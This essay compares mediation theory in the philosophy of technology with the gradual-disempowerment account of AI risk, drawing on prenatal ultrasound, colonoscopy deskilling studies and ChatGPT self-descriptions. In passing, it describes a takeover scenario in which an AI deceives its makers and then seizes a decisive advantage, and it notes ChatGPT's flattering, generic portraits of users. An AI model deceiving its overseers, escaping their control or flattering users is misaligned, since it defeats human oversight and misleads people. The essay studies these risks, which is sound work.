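# Mediation theory and gradual disempowerment: do they share a picture of AI risk?

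## Mediation theory, gradual disempowerment and the question of common ground

Mediation theory, an approach in the philosophy of technology, holds that technologies help to shape both the people who use them and the world they encounter. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed it from postphenomenology, the American philosopher Don Ihde's school, which studies how particular technologies shape human experience and action. Gradual disempowerment is a newer idea from AI safety research. It refers to a possible future in which people slowly, and perhaps permanently, lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the roles they now play. In this future, no AI system seizes power or needs to want it.

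Mediation theorists tend to distrust talk of technology as a threat to humanity, while researchers who write about gradual disempowerment think humanity may face such a threat. Yet both groups describe people changing gradually along with their machines, which raises the question of whether they share a picture of what technology does. If they do, a reader who accepts Verbeek's philosophy has no general reason to dismiss warnings of a slow AI catastrophe. If the similarity is only superficial, the philosophy may leave that reader badly prepared for a new type of change.

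### One phone, four relations

Mediation theorists work with a three-part scheme, human–technology–world, in which "world" covers whatever a person perceives or acts on, such as a street, a temperature or another human being. The technology sits between the human and the world and affects both. They think that describing a phone as a channel that carries words between two people, each with an existing character and set of friends, leaves out most of what happens.

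In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), Ihde distinguished four ways people relate to technologies. A person can relate to the same phone in all four ways in one morning.

When a woman phones her sister, she attends to her sister's voice and hardly notices the phone, much as people who wear glasses look through the lenses and not at them. Ihde called this an embodiment relation, because the device works like an extension of the body, and he wrote it as (I–technology) → world. When she checks the weather forecast, she looks at the screen and interprets it, the way one reads a thermometer and knows that it is freezing outside without feeling cold. If the forecast is wrong, she may not find out until the weather arrives. This is a hermeneutic relation, after the Greek for interpreting, and is written as I → (technology–world).

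Next she tells the voice assistant to set a timer, and it asks her for how long. For a moment she deals with the device itself as a kind of counterpart. Ihde calls this an alterity relation, from the Latin for "other", and writes it as I → technology (–world). A cash machine is a common example. Then she puts the phone in her bag, where it keeps collecting messages. This is a background relation, because the phone, like central heating, has become part of the setting in which she acts, and she will notice it mainly if it stops working.

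The same device can have several roles, which postphenomenologists call "multistability". *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* (Rosenberger, 2024) explains that a technology always has more than one possible use and meaning, but never an unlimited number. A pen, for example, can be used to write or, in films, to stab. For this reason, Ihde was suspicious of critics who generalised about what technology as such does to people, and he often rejected their work as totalising.

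Mediation theory also makes a bolder claim, called co-constitution, that humans and technologies become what they are through their relation and do not enter it ready-made. Verbeek (2013) writes in *Technology design as experimental ethics* that phones help to shape how human beings are "real" for each other. Before mobile phones, people could assume that a friend who didn't answer was out. Now they may wonder whether the friend is busy, cross or in trouble, and expect an explanation. Having a phone has also made its owner someone who owes replies. People have changed the phone too, which companies first sold for talking and many owners now use for nearly everything else.

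Co-constitution has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, people and tools influence each other over time, which hardly anyone denies. In the strong sense, no human being is already fully formed before technology shapes them. Verbeek means the strong sense. In a 2011 formulation that Rosenberger quotes, he denies that preexisting subjects act upon a preexisting world of objects. His case against treating technology as an adversary depends on the strong sense, but a worry about AI requires only the weak one.

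### Being against gravity

Verbeek argues that much ethics of technology assumes, without saying so, that humanity and technology are locked in a struggle. Some inventions help, others threaten, and the ethicist works as a border guard who decides which may pass. He calls this the opposition model. He objects that humans and technology cannot be understood apart from each other, so they are not two separate parties that could fight. He compares describing their relation as struggle and threat to giving a moral verdict on gravity or language, which it makes little sense to be "against" because they form the basis of our existence.

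Verbeek accepts that the word "struggle" might be kept in one sense. Martin Heidegger described a painting as a struggle between its materials and the world that appears in them. In Van Gogh's painting of a pair of peasant shoes, for example, the paint and the shoes need each other, so their struggle is not a form of oppression. Verbeek thinks that forms of human life emerge in a similar way from people's dealings with their devices.

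A companion article, *Resistance is futile* (Verbeek, 2013), extends the point to politics. Verbeek criticizes Andrew Feenberg, a political philosopher of technology, for relying on a model of oppression versus liberation. Following Michel Foucault's late work, Verbeek treats power relations as the networks in which people become subjects, rather than as outside threats. If that is right, resistance is the wrong basic stance. He proposes "accompaniment" instead, an ethics of helping to shape a technology rather than judging it from outside.

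One objection is that anything goes if our standards are themselves products of life with technology, because no one would have a position from which to criticise it. Verbeek answers with another of Foucault's ideas, the "limit attitude". Critics cannot step outside a technologically mediated life, but they can go to its edges and ask where the mediations come from, what they do and whether they could be different. Verbeek also says more than once that human beings are not powerless victims of technology, that some relations between people and technologies are undesirable, and that people can still reject a technology. Rosenberger, who belongs to the same school, gives an example of rejection when he calls for overturning the whole arrangement around the preserved frog used for dissection in North American classrooms. He argues that the frog turns computer simulations into mere "alternatives",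 which then imitate a corpse down to the digital scalpel, and turns a reluctant pupil into a conscientious objector.

The gravity argument works well against someone who opposes technology in general, but few people do, including few of those who worry about AI. It doesn't refute opposition to a particular technology or to one way of arranging it, as Verbeek himself acknowledges in his qualification. Builders put railings on balconies without being against gravity. Something that helps to make us what we are can also ruin us, just as some upbringings do lasting damage. If one accepts strong co-constitution, the argument does rule out the complaint that AI is intruding on a humanity that was complete without it.

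Verbeek has since applied the same thought to AI. The University of Amsterdam's *AI and education at the UvA* (2023) reports that he told an audience there, as the university's rector, that "technology is not our opponent". He said people often see AI as a competitor because it looks like an artificial agent that takes over human tasks, and he compared this reaction with the fears that greeted writing, including Plato's. In his view, AI connects people to the world by helping them understand it and act in it. But he also warned that ChatGPT's text seems human-written when it is not, which blurs the line between real and unreal, and he asked his listeners to accept AI without becoming fatalistic.

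The lecture was about exams, research and teaching, so it would be a stretch to read a position on human extinction into it. Verbeek has at least been close to that debate. UN News (2018) reported that he hosted a UNESCO round table on AI, in an article that also described fears of a superintelligence escaping human control. He is now also a prominent voice in Dutch science policy. Hemmer, in *Farewell rector Peter-Paul Verbeek*, interviewed him in August 2026, the week before he left the university to become president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. It is hard to infer from a talk about education how he would answer the claim that AI may leave people with no necessary role in society, but the talk shows that he would probably start by doubting the image of AI as a competitor.

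### Six steps to disempowerment

That specific claim received its best-known statement in January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the word "alignment" in a broad sense. AI researchers usually apply it to an AI system that does what its designers intend. Here it also describes a whole economy or government, and it means the degree to which such a system gives people what they want. The authors do not claim that present societies are just, only that they serve human wishes to a fair extent and could serve them much less. Their argument has six steps:

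1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly produce outcomes that people want. Nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy (explicit alignment), and the systems need human work and thought in order to function (implicit alignment). The need is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
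3. If the systems come to rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems are linked, so trouble in one aggravates trouble in the others. Economic power can buy influence over regulation, for instance, and friendlier regulation brings more economic power.
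6. If the drift goes far enough, especially in several systems together, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. In the end they may be unable even to keep themselves alive. The authors count this as an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

The argument depends most on its third step. It is plausible that a system which needs people less will treat them less well by default, but less obvious that deliberate control must weaken along with the need. A pensioner's vote counts as much as a worker's, although the pensioner earns no taxable wages. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that pensioners vote in states which still depend on workers, taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and that no one knows how votes would fare in a state that depended on none of them. That reply is fair, but it also means that history cannot directly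 confirm the third step.

In the scenario that has dominated discussion of AI risk, a capable AI system with goals of its own deceives its makers for a while and then acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage. This requires a jump in capability or a coordinated betrayal, and there is a culprit. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that needs none of these. AI improves gradually, and people and institutions adopt it through choices that each make sense to whoever makes them. Firms adopt it because their competitors do, and a firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that relaxes it. States face similar pressure from other states. Lonely people find patience and affection in a machine that they could not easily find elsewhere.

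Building AI systems that do what their designers intend is the obvious remedy for a treacherous AI, but it is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, which can continue while every system does as its users ask. "Gradual Disempowerment" also distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may live well, even better than today, while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they lose the means to meet basic needs. A sudden takeover usually skips the comfortable stage, and that comfort may be part of what makes gradual disempowerment hard to notice.

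The AI researcher Paul Christiano anticipated much of this in 2019. In *What failure looks like*, he argued that machine learning could bring about a slow-rolling catastrophe by making people better at getting whatever they can measure. Others have since described their own slow scenarios. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's version, many smaller harms accumulate until one event triggers society's collapse.

### Where the likeness comes from

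A manager might let software draft her replies to job applicants. After some months it also ranks the applicants, and she reads only the top ten. A year later she approves its choice, usually within a minute. A mediation theorist would describe how the software has changed what an applicant is to her and what she means by her own judgment. Kulveit and his co-authors would point out that the firm now needs her judgment less. In both accounts, the change comes from people's ordinary use of a tool they find helpful, without a hostile machine or a sudden break.

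Both accounts also draw attention to influence that people rarely notice. Verbeek borrows a scheme from the design researcher Nynke Tromp, who sorts the effects of technology by how strong and how visible they are. A speed bump has a strong, visible effect, while a multi-storey building without a lift has a strong but hidden one, because people have to take the stairs even though nothing instructs them to. The implicit alignment in the second step of the disempowerment argument is hidden in a similar way, since nobody designed the economy's need for workers as a safeguard and few people think of it as one.

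Kulveit and colleagues share some vocabulary with mediation theory, but the two accounts begin to disagree over what "mediation" covers. Kulveit and colleagues observe that technology and culture have always shaped each other, and they describe the printing press as "mediating" how culture spreads. They write that earlier technologies remained tools that mediated human participation in culture, and people stayed indispensable, whereas AI is the first technology that could replace human thought in every role it plays in culture. They therefore use "mediation" for a safe condition that AI may end, while Verbeek uses it to describe every human condition, including life in the age of AI.

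The overlap does not seem to come from borrowing. The body of *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions neither Ihde nor Verbeek. Its closest links to the philosophy of technology are Marshall McLuhan on print and Allan Dafoe on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. No published work appears to compare the two accounts directly, so any comparison has to start from each account's claims about its own subject.

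### Five questions

Slow change without a malicious actor is a very general pattern, which also fits rust and the decline of a language. Testing whether two accounts share more than this pattern requires questions on which they could differ. Five such questions seem useful, though a particular technology may bear on only one or two of them.

The two accounts at first agree that the change comes through human practice rather than from outside it. Verbeek denies that technology is an outside force, and Kulveit and colleagues locate the cause in people and institutions who follow their own incentives. This agreement may not hold for the later stages of gradual disempowerment, which include AI systems that communicate mainly with one another and take part in culture almost independently of people. It is hard to say through whose practice the change would then be coming. Competition complicates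 the agreement too, because if everyone who resists AI loses to someone who does not, the process starts to look like an outside force even though it consists only of human choices.

The human–technology–world scheme includes a human by definition, because mediation requires somebody whose world is mediated. That makes it easy to overlook the difference between being affected and being needed. Suppose a woman gets her news, companionship and income from AI systems, and nothing in society depends on what she does. A mediation theorist would find plenty to describe in her life, including all four of Ihde's relations. Yet she is a clear case of what Kulveit and colleagues warn about. They illustrate the difference with the calculator, which took over arithmetic but still required someone who understood when and why to calculate. They think AI can increasingly take over that judgment too. Verbeek's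 remark that AI connects people to the world could be true of this woman, and their worry would still stand.

Mediation theory mainly studies particular technologies, while the gradual disempowerment argument concerns the combined effect of many decisions to adopt them. Verbeek discusses the philosopher Steven Dorrestijn's division of technology's influences into those "to the hand", "before the eye", "behind the back" and "above the head". The last group contains the grand theories about technology in general, hopeful or gloomy, and Verbeek sets it aside because designers make only concrete technologies. This is sensible for a chapter on design, but it excludes the level at which a claim about civilisation would have to be made. Mediation theory does extend beyond individual devices, since influences "behind the back" include infrastructure such as public transport, and Verbeek counts social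 practices among the things that technologies mediate. Still, Rosenberger says that postphenomenology does not purport to be a political, ethical or social theory and contains no account of democracy or capitalism. He expects postphenomenologists to combine it with theories that do. In the disempowerment argument, a thousand firms can each make a reasonable decision to automate, with good results in every office, while together they weaken the position of everyone who works for a living. Studying each office separately would not reveal that combined effect.

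Both sides have nearly the same difficulty in saying by what standard a change is a loss. Kulveit and colleagues measure social systems by what people want, but concede in a footnote that culture shapes what people want. They note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have made no sense to many earlier societies, though they maintain that one can still judge how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. Verbeek goes further. He thinks a technological life shapes even the critic's standards, and he speaks of improving the quality of lives "as lived with technology". If AI changes people so that they no longer mind having little influence, a measure based on satisfied wishes might register no loss. Kulveit and colleagues would still see a loss, even if living standards did not fall, because humanity would no longer be able to direct resources toward ends of its own.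 In practice, they treat influence as valuable beyond the satisfaction it brings. Verbeek's qualification about undesirable relations also requires some standard, and co-constitution alone does not provide it.

*Can the change be undone?* Kulveit and colleagues argue that past societies, however terrible, still depended on human beings, who kept some influence over them, and that systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI took over the human roles, that limit could disappear. The usual means of correction would go too, because strikes and protests work by withholding something that others need. Kulveit and colleagues call the likely result effectively irreversible, although they believe that intervention is possible now. Verbeek, by contrast, uses his limit attitude to look for what is contingent in arrangements that seem necessary. He wants people to give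 up the hope of controlling technology and instead "govern" their entanglement with it, which presupposes that they still have some influence over the process. But a permanent change is not necessarily a disaster. Literate societies have not gone back to memory and recitation, and few people who can read would call the arrival of writing a catastrophe. The disempowerment argument needs a change that is both permanent and bad by some defensible standard, and that also removes the means by which people could later decide they had made a mistake. Writing did not remove those means, and by most accounts it added to them.

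## Medical imaging: prenatal ultrasound and AI-assisted colonoscopy

Mediation theory is most persuasive when it describes prenatal ultrasound. Verbeek's *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (2008) starts from Dutch practice at the time, when every pregnant woman could have two routine scans. The first, between the tenth and twelfth weeks, dated the pregnancy and measured the thickness of the fold at the back of the fetus's neck, which helps doctors estimate the chance of Down's syndrome. The second, at twenty weeks, covered the whole body and could reveal anything from a heart condition to a harelip. It still left time for an abortion, which Dutch law allowed, under certain conditions, until the twenty-fourth week.

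### From picture to decision

An ultrasound scanner sends sound into the body and turns the echoes into an image. Parents have to read the fetus off a screen, so they have what Ihde called a hermeneutic relation with it. On the screen, a fetus a few centimetres long can look as big as a newborn. The mother's body isn't visible, so the fetus seems to float in empty space, already separate from her. If the scan reveals the sex, the parents can start using a name. The fetus becomes a separate person to them months before the birth, and many keep the first print in the baby album.

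Ultrasound also makes the fetus a patient. Software measures its body, and doctors use the measurements to estimate its risk of particular diseases. Parents used to discover congenital defects at birth. Once doctors can detect a defect in time for an abortion, the suffering it causes looks preventable. Verbeek writes that "expecting a child" turns into "choosing a child". He considers this the scan's most important effect because parents must now decide about the life of their unborn child. Many of them came only to see the baby and never asked to make that decision.

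A couple can refuse the scan, but refusing is now a decision too, and it stands out in a society where most people accept the scan and many think it irresponsible to refuse. If their child is born with a serious condition, they will be parents who could have known beforehand. Having the scan for only one purpose is also difficult. Verbeek imagines a couple who want the early scan only to learn the due date. They know that the person doing the scan may notice a thick neck fold, and they will find it hard not to search that person's face for a sign of it.

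The early scan also gave only a probability. To be certain, a woman needed amniocentesis, in which a doctor takes fluid from the womb with a needle. This caused a miscarriage in about 1 case in 250. A couple with an estimated 1-in-400 chance of having a child with Down's syndrome was therefore more likely to lose the pregnancy through the test than to have an affected child. Verbeek thinks that many parents implicitly accepted this trade-off. Blood tests for fetal DNA have since allowed many couples to avoid that risk, although a worrying result still leads to the same kind of follow-up.

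Ultrasound also changes other relationships. The mother loses her privileged knowledge of the fetus to professionals, who may begin to monitor her habits and treat her body as an environment that could harm the fetus. Fathers tend to feel more involved, and employers more readily give them time off for a medical scan than for a visit to the midwife. Ultrasound may discourage abortion because parents see a person on the screen, which is why pro-life campaigns use the pictures, but it may also encourage abortion when it reveals a defect. Verbeek supports the second claim with a newspaper report that the twenty-week scan seemed to have increased abortions for lesser defects such as a harelip. This evidence is weak, but his main point doesn't depend on it, because parents who continue a pregnancy after a scan have also made a decision.

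He returned to the example in his book *Moralizing Technology* (2011), this time writing as a father. A reviewer for Public Discourse, who thinks the book's analysis sometimes falls short on moral grounds, quotes him as saying that the scan "had reorganized the relations between our unborn child and ourselves".

The philosopher Aaron Smith has argued that a human "prime mover" always stands behind such arrangements, however hard it may be to find. Verbeek rejects this because he thinks the parents' intentions form only through their dealings with the technology. Still, people in the Dutch health service chose to offer both scans to everyone, and legislators chose the twenty-four-week limit. If a clinic used the same machine only to date pregnancies, far fewer parents would become decision-makers. Verbeek partly allows for this, since he says the scan's effects come partly from how hospitals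 organise it. His account describes a screening programme better than it describes a device.

Verbeek also thinks that parents keep a kind of freedom. He takes this idea of freedom from Foucault, and it consists in how people relate to the things that shape them. Parents can use the scan only to estimate the due date. They can learn the risk to prepare for a child with health problems, and refuse amniocentesis. They can deliberately choose to have every test, or none. Verbeek concedes that they cannot make the possibility of screening go away.

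### When a value changes its meaning

People's standards can change along with their options. In an example Verbeek borrows from the philosopher Gerard de Vries, critics condemned anaesthesia on moral and theological grounds when surgeons first used it, whereas today it would be immoral to operate without it. Those critics might have seen our attitude as the bottom of a slippery slope.

Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, tried to observe a change of this kind as it happened. They studied how people in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera, gave new meanings to privacy. For instance, someone who had thought of privacy as control over letters and bank records might begin to think of it as being able to sit in a café without wondering whether the stranger opposite is filming, a concern that hardly arose before.

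The study addresses the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects and hard to change by the time people do. Shifting values make the dilemma worse, because people may eventually judge the technology by standards it helped to form. Kudina and Verbeek propose watching "morality in the making", as people argue about a new device, and using what they observe to anticipate those standards modestly, without claiming to predict them.

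The shift in values around anaesthesia is easy to defend because its first critics also understood and disliked pain. People who had stopped minding a loss of influence might have no comparable reason to offer. The Google Glass discussions also took place while public opinion mattered commercially, because Google needed people who were willing to wear the glasses. It stopped selling them to consumers in 2015, whatever part the privacy complaints played in that decision.

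### Affected, but still necessary

The disempowerment argument gives little cause for alarm about prenatal ultrasound, which changes parents deeply but does not displace them. Pregnancy still requires a mother, a sonographer holds the probe, a doctor explains the result, and the parents decide. Some influence passes from the mother to professionals, which may be an injustice to her, particularly if they start policing how she lives. But that influence stays with people, and society needs people as much as it did before.

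The pressure to accept the scan resembles something in the argument of Kulveit and his co-authors. Each couple who accept make refusal look a little stranger to the next couple, without anyone having to decree that refusing is irresponsible. Here mediation theory explains an effect of many separate choices, a kind of effect it often leaves out. The consequences of refusing are different, though. Parents who refuse a scan may meet with disapproval, but they still have their child, whereas a firm that refuses AI may go out of business.

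### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

In colonoscopy, AI does part of a doctor's own work. The doctor, an endoscopist, passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. AI systems analyse the video in real time and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

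In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to doctors who get used to the marks and then work without them. Four Polish centres installed an AI system at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, doctors worked with or without the AI depending on the date of the appointment. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the installation to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

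Before they began using AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

In the same later months, colonoscopies with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%. A hospital that compared only its current examinations would conclude that AI raised the rate by about three percentage points. But the assisted rate looks no better than the rate before the AI was installed, and perhaps worse, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already come to depend on it.

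The study has serious weaknesses. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall in the detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

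The detection rate also fell much more among the five female endoscopists (15.1 percentage points) than among the fourteen men (2.9 points, a change small enough to be chance). The five women account for roughly two-thirds of the overall decline, and nobody has explained why. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were found about as often as before. In a December 2025 reply to letters about the study, three of its authors said it was meant to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

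### Later studies

The closest thing to a follow-up to the Polish study comes from Norway and shares one of its authors, Yuichi Mori. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate hardly changed: it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was no real improvement on the rate before AI. The study found no lasting gain or loss of skill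 in either group.

Pedersen and his co-authors suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. That is possible, but the Norwegian trial did not test doctors without AI during the middle phase, so it could not have shown a dip followed by a recovery. It also did not count polyps under 5 millimetres. The Polish figure for advanced adenomas stayed steady, so the doctors there may have been missing mainly very small growths. If so, the Norwegian trial could have missed the same decline.

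A Japanese study is closer to the Polish conditions. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, examined a centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. In 2,356 colonoscopies without AI, detection did not decline over the three years, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. Practice alone might have improved their detection, which could hide a small loss of skill from using AI. Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with a large, general effect like the one reported from Poland.

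*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), the largest study so far, covered American veterans' hospitals, some of which were randomly selected to receive AI devices. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without. The study was not designed to settle whether the devices deskill doctors, and it left that question open. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence so far makes a short-term dip in some doctors' skill plausible but does not establish a lasting loss.

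### What kind of loss would it be?

Suppose that the Polish doctors really did get worse. A mediation theorist might first point out that their "unassisted" examinations still used a high-definition camera on a flexible tube, and that the doctors had to learn to spot adenomas on a monitor. An earlier technology had made this skill possible, so the AI did not intrude on a purely human craft. The finding would also fit mediation theory because the effect appeared when the AI was off, so the tool would have changed the doctors as well as their examinations, although the weak sense of co-constitution is enough to explain this.

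Kudina and de Boer (2021), in *Co-designing diagnosis*, apply mediation theory to machine learning in medicine. They argue that trying to remove bias from diagnostic algorithms distracts people from the fact that diagnosis is interpretation, in which bias can be productive. For example, a doctor who expects growths behind the folds of the bowel will look there. On this view, one should ask where a mark on the screen draws the doctor's attention and what the doctor then stops looking at. One clue comes from an experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues, in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI.

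De Boer and Kudina (2022), in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, add that debate about these systems concentrates on measurable risks and harms and neglects qualitative moral effects. A detection rate does not measure whether a doctor still feels responsible for a growth that the AI failed to mark. Allan Tucker, another expert the Science Media Centre consulted, pointed out that a doctor who wrongly overrules the AI will have to defend the decision, so agreeing may feel safer. Similarly, parents who decline a scan have to justify something that once needed no justification.

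All this is ordinary mediation and doesn't yet amount to disempowerment. The AI marks suspicious spots, but a doctor must still steer the camera, expose the bowel wall, judge what the mark shows and remove the growth. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over one part of a task, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. They compare this to the effect of calculators, which Kulveit and colleagues also use as an example of a technology that left people indispensable. Sharma and colleagues, who studied 1.5 million chatbot conversations, also hold that people can lose a skill without being disempowered.

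The Polish figures do illustrate one mechanism that the disempowerment argument relies on. If they are right, a hospital that adopts the AI and then reviews its results will always find that examinations with AI do better than those without, and will keep using it. The hospital can no longer make the comparison with its own doctors before the AI arrived, which might have made it hesitate. Each decision to continue would be reasonable, yet the hospital could still end up worse off than when it began, with doctors less able to manage without the system. Doctors would then depend on the AI, but early disempowerment would also require hospitals to depend less on doctors, and none of these studies reports that.

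### Getting the skill back

For doctors who once had the skill, the prospects look good. The Norwegian endoscopists performed about as well after the AI was withdrawn as before it was introduced, without special retraining. If Osmani is right that the Polish doctors had merely changed their habits, some deliberate practice might be enough for them. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Those records would also let a hospital keep comparing the two, which it otherwise could not do.

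Doctors who train with AI from the start may be harder to help, because they have no earlier skill to recover. In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who wait for the AI's marks will never develop the visual search of the best endoscopists, and they want training programmes to include sessions without AI. The Norwegian trial offers limited reassurance about trainees, since even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. Jason Dominitz, who led the American study, shared the concern. In *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, published by GI & Hepatology News, he asked whether trainees would learn to look for green boxes instead of polyps. He compared the devices to blind-spot indicators in cars, which may leave drivers less careful in cars without them but may also prevent accidents.

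His own organisation has decided to buy the devices for all of its hospitals. That is a reasonable response to a four-point rise in detection, but its doctors will have fewer occasions to work without AI. Practice sessions take time and need a teacher who can still find adenomas unaided. Hospitals have a reason to pay for these sessions as long as they expect the system to fail occasionally, but if it becomes reliable enough, they may invest less in the human skill.

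## People who ask a chatbot to describe them

Endoscopists let software do part of their looking, and some people let it do part of working out what they are like. In October 2024, a prompt spread online that asked ChatGPT to tell users one thing about themselves that they might not know. TechRadar's *New ChatGPT prompt goes viral with Sam Altman’s approval* reports that Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, reposted it with the words "love this". In April 2025, OpenAI invited users to ask ChatGPT to describe them, as a teaser for the chatbot's improved memory. Ambrogi (2025), in *What ChatGPT Has Learned About Me*, admitted that he couldn't resist and published the result, which introduced him as "The Legal Tech Whisperer".

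Mediation theorists have now studied this practice. In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Anthony Longo and Olya Kudina (2026) use it to argue that a private chat with an AI system is already public and political. If they are right, mediation theorists, including Kudina, who also co-wrote the Google Glass study, can explain more about change across a whole society than their critics have allowed. This is the kind of change the disempowerment argument is about.

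The material is a small collection of already published blog posts, news features, Reddit comments and academic reflections, with no new interviews or surveys. The blogger Adam Chandler asked ChatGPT to describe him from all their chats. It described an "eloquent, reflective, intellectually curious" person who, he wrote, "sounded like me without being about me". Amanda Smith, writing for CNET, asked for something she didn't know about herself and found that ChatGPT could only connect details she had already supplied. Eric Hal Schwartz, a technology journalist, wanted a picture of his life and first had to explain that he was a writer, not a photographer. On Reddit, people posted ChatGPT's guesses at how others would describe them.

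The researcher Faith Jeremiah noticed her own impatience, frustration and excitement while writing with GPT-4. Alfonso Santarpia studied the use of ChatGPT in poetry therapy. It helped participants recognise dormant feelings but also risked creating an illusion of intimacy.

### Four movements

Longo and Kudina find four movements in these accounts, and a user may go through them many times. The first is emotional. The user is curious or wants recognition, and the chatbot gives a fluent, kind description. At this point the user hardly notices the software and sees only a pleasing picture, much as someone on the phone listens to the caller and forgets the handset.

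Then the user reads something that seems wrong. Suppose ChatGPT describes a man as patient. He thinks of his children and objects that he is patient only at work. He is now paying attention to the software and its limits, and by correcting it he has put into words something he had never spelled out. Longo and Kudina value these mistakes because they turn a passive reader into an interpreter.

Some users share the descriptions they receive. In the Reddit discussion, one person remarked that ChatGPT's description fitted "basically everyone on Reddit". This is perhaps the best evidence for the value of sharing, since someone who keeps a flattering description private can't easily find out that thousands of other people have received nearly the same one.

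With repetition, the practice becomes a habit. Users learn how to word their prompts, what tone to expect and how to present themselves. The model also changes as its makers retrain it. Longo and Kudina therefore call this co-evolution, in which the person, the technology and the world they share all change somewhat.

### Kudina's loop of interpretation

The four movements are based on a model from Kudina's earlier work, the "hermeneutic lemniscate" (a lemniscate is a figure of eight on its side). Kudina starts from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's idea that people interpret things through their own past and a tradition they share with others, and that whatever they come to understand becomes part of what they bring next time. Kudina adds technology to this process. People form expectations of a device, often before they use it. The device then affects how they see the world and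 their own lives, so they have changed a little by the time they return to it.

Suppose a woman hears that ChatGPT is good at reading people and asks it to describe her. The description mentions a talent for organising. She starts to notice when she organises things, and she asks ChatGPT about jobs in management. The next description draws on those questions and says more about the talent. Her questions helped shape the description, so she did not simply receive it, and neither she nor ChatGPT ever had a finished version of who she is. This is co-constitution in the strong sense. Kudina thinks the process never ends, so the woman may still decide that she hates organising.

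She may also get stuck with one picture of herself. The philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) describes "narrative railroading" in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, where personalised recommendations turn a passing interest, such as pottery, into a fixed part of someone's self-image. Kudina's loop fits equally well whether the woman revises her picture of herself or can't get away from it. It describes how meanings change, but not whether a particular change leaves a person freer.

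### Inside and outside the black box

Critics often call AI systems "black boxes" because outsiders can see the inputs and outputs but not how one becomes the other. Longo and Kudina think the metaphor assumes that whatever matters politically about an algorithm is hidden in its code or training data, and that the algorithm is a self-contained thing that acts on people from outside. Anyone who accepts both assumptions will conclude that users are helpless until someone reveals how the algorithm works.

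Longo and Kudina argue against the idea of hidden politics with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford tours the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university, as if it were another building. Longo and Kudina think people make a similar mistake when they look for political meaning in source code. Most people couldn't understand a company's code if the company published it, but Uber drivers have learned to exploit the app's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm. Like the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, Longo and Kudina locate politics in what people can see, discuss and judge together. Arendt also held that people show who they are only by appearing before others, which is why sharing the descriptions matters so much to the argument.

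The loop is their answer to the idea that the algorithm is an outside force. If person, technology and world keep reshaping one another, the algorithm is always part of that process. This is Verbeek's argument against the opposition model, applied to software.

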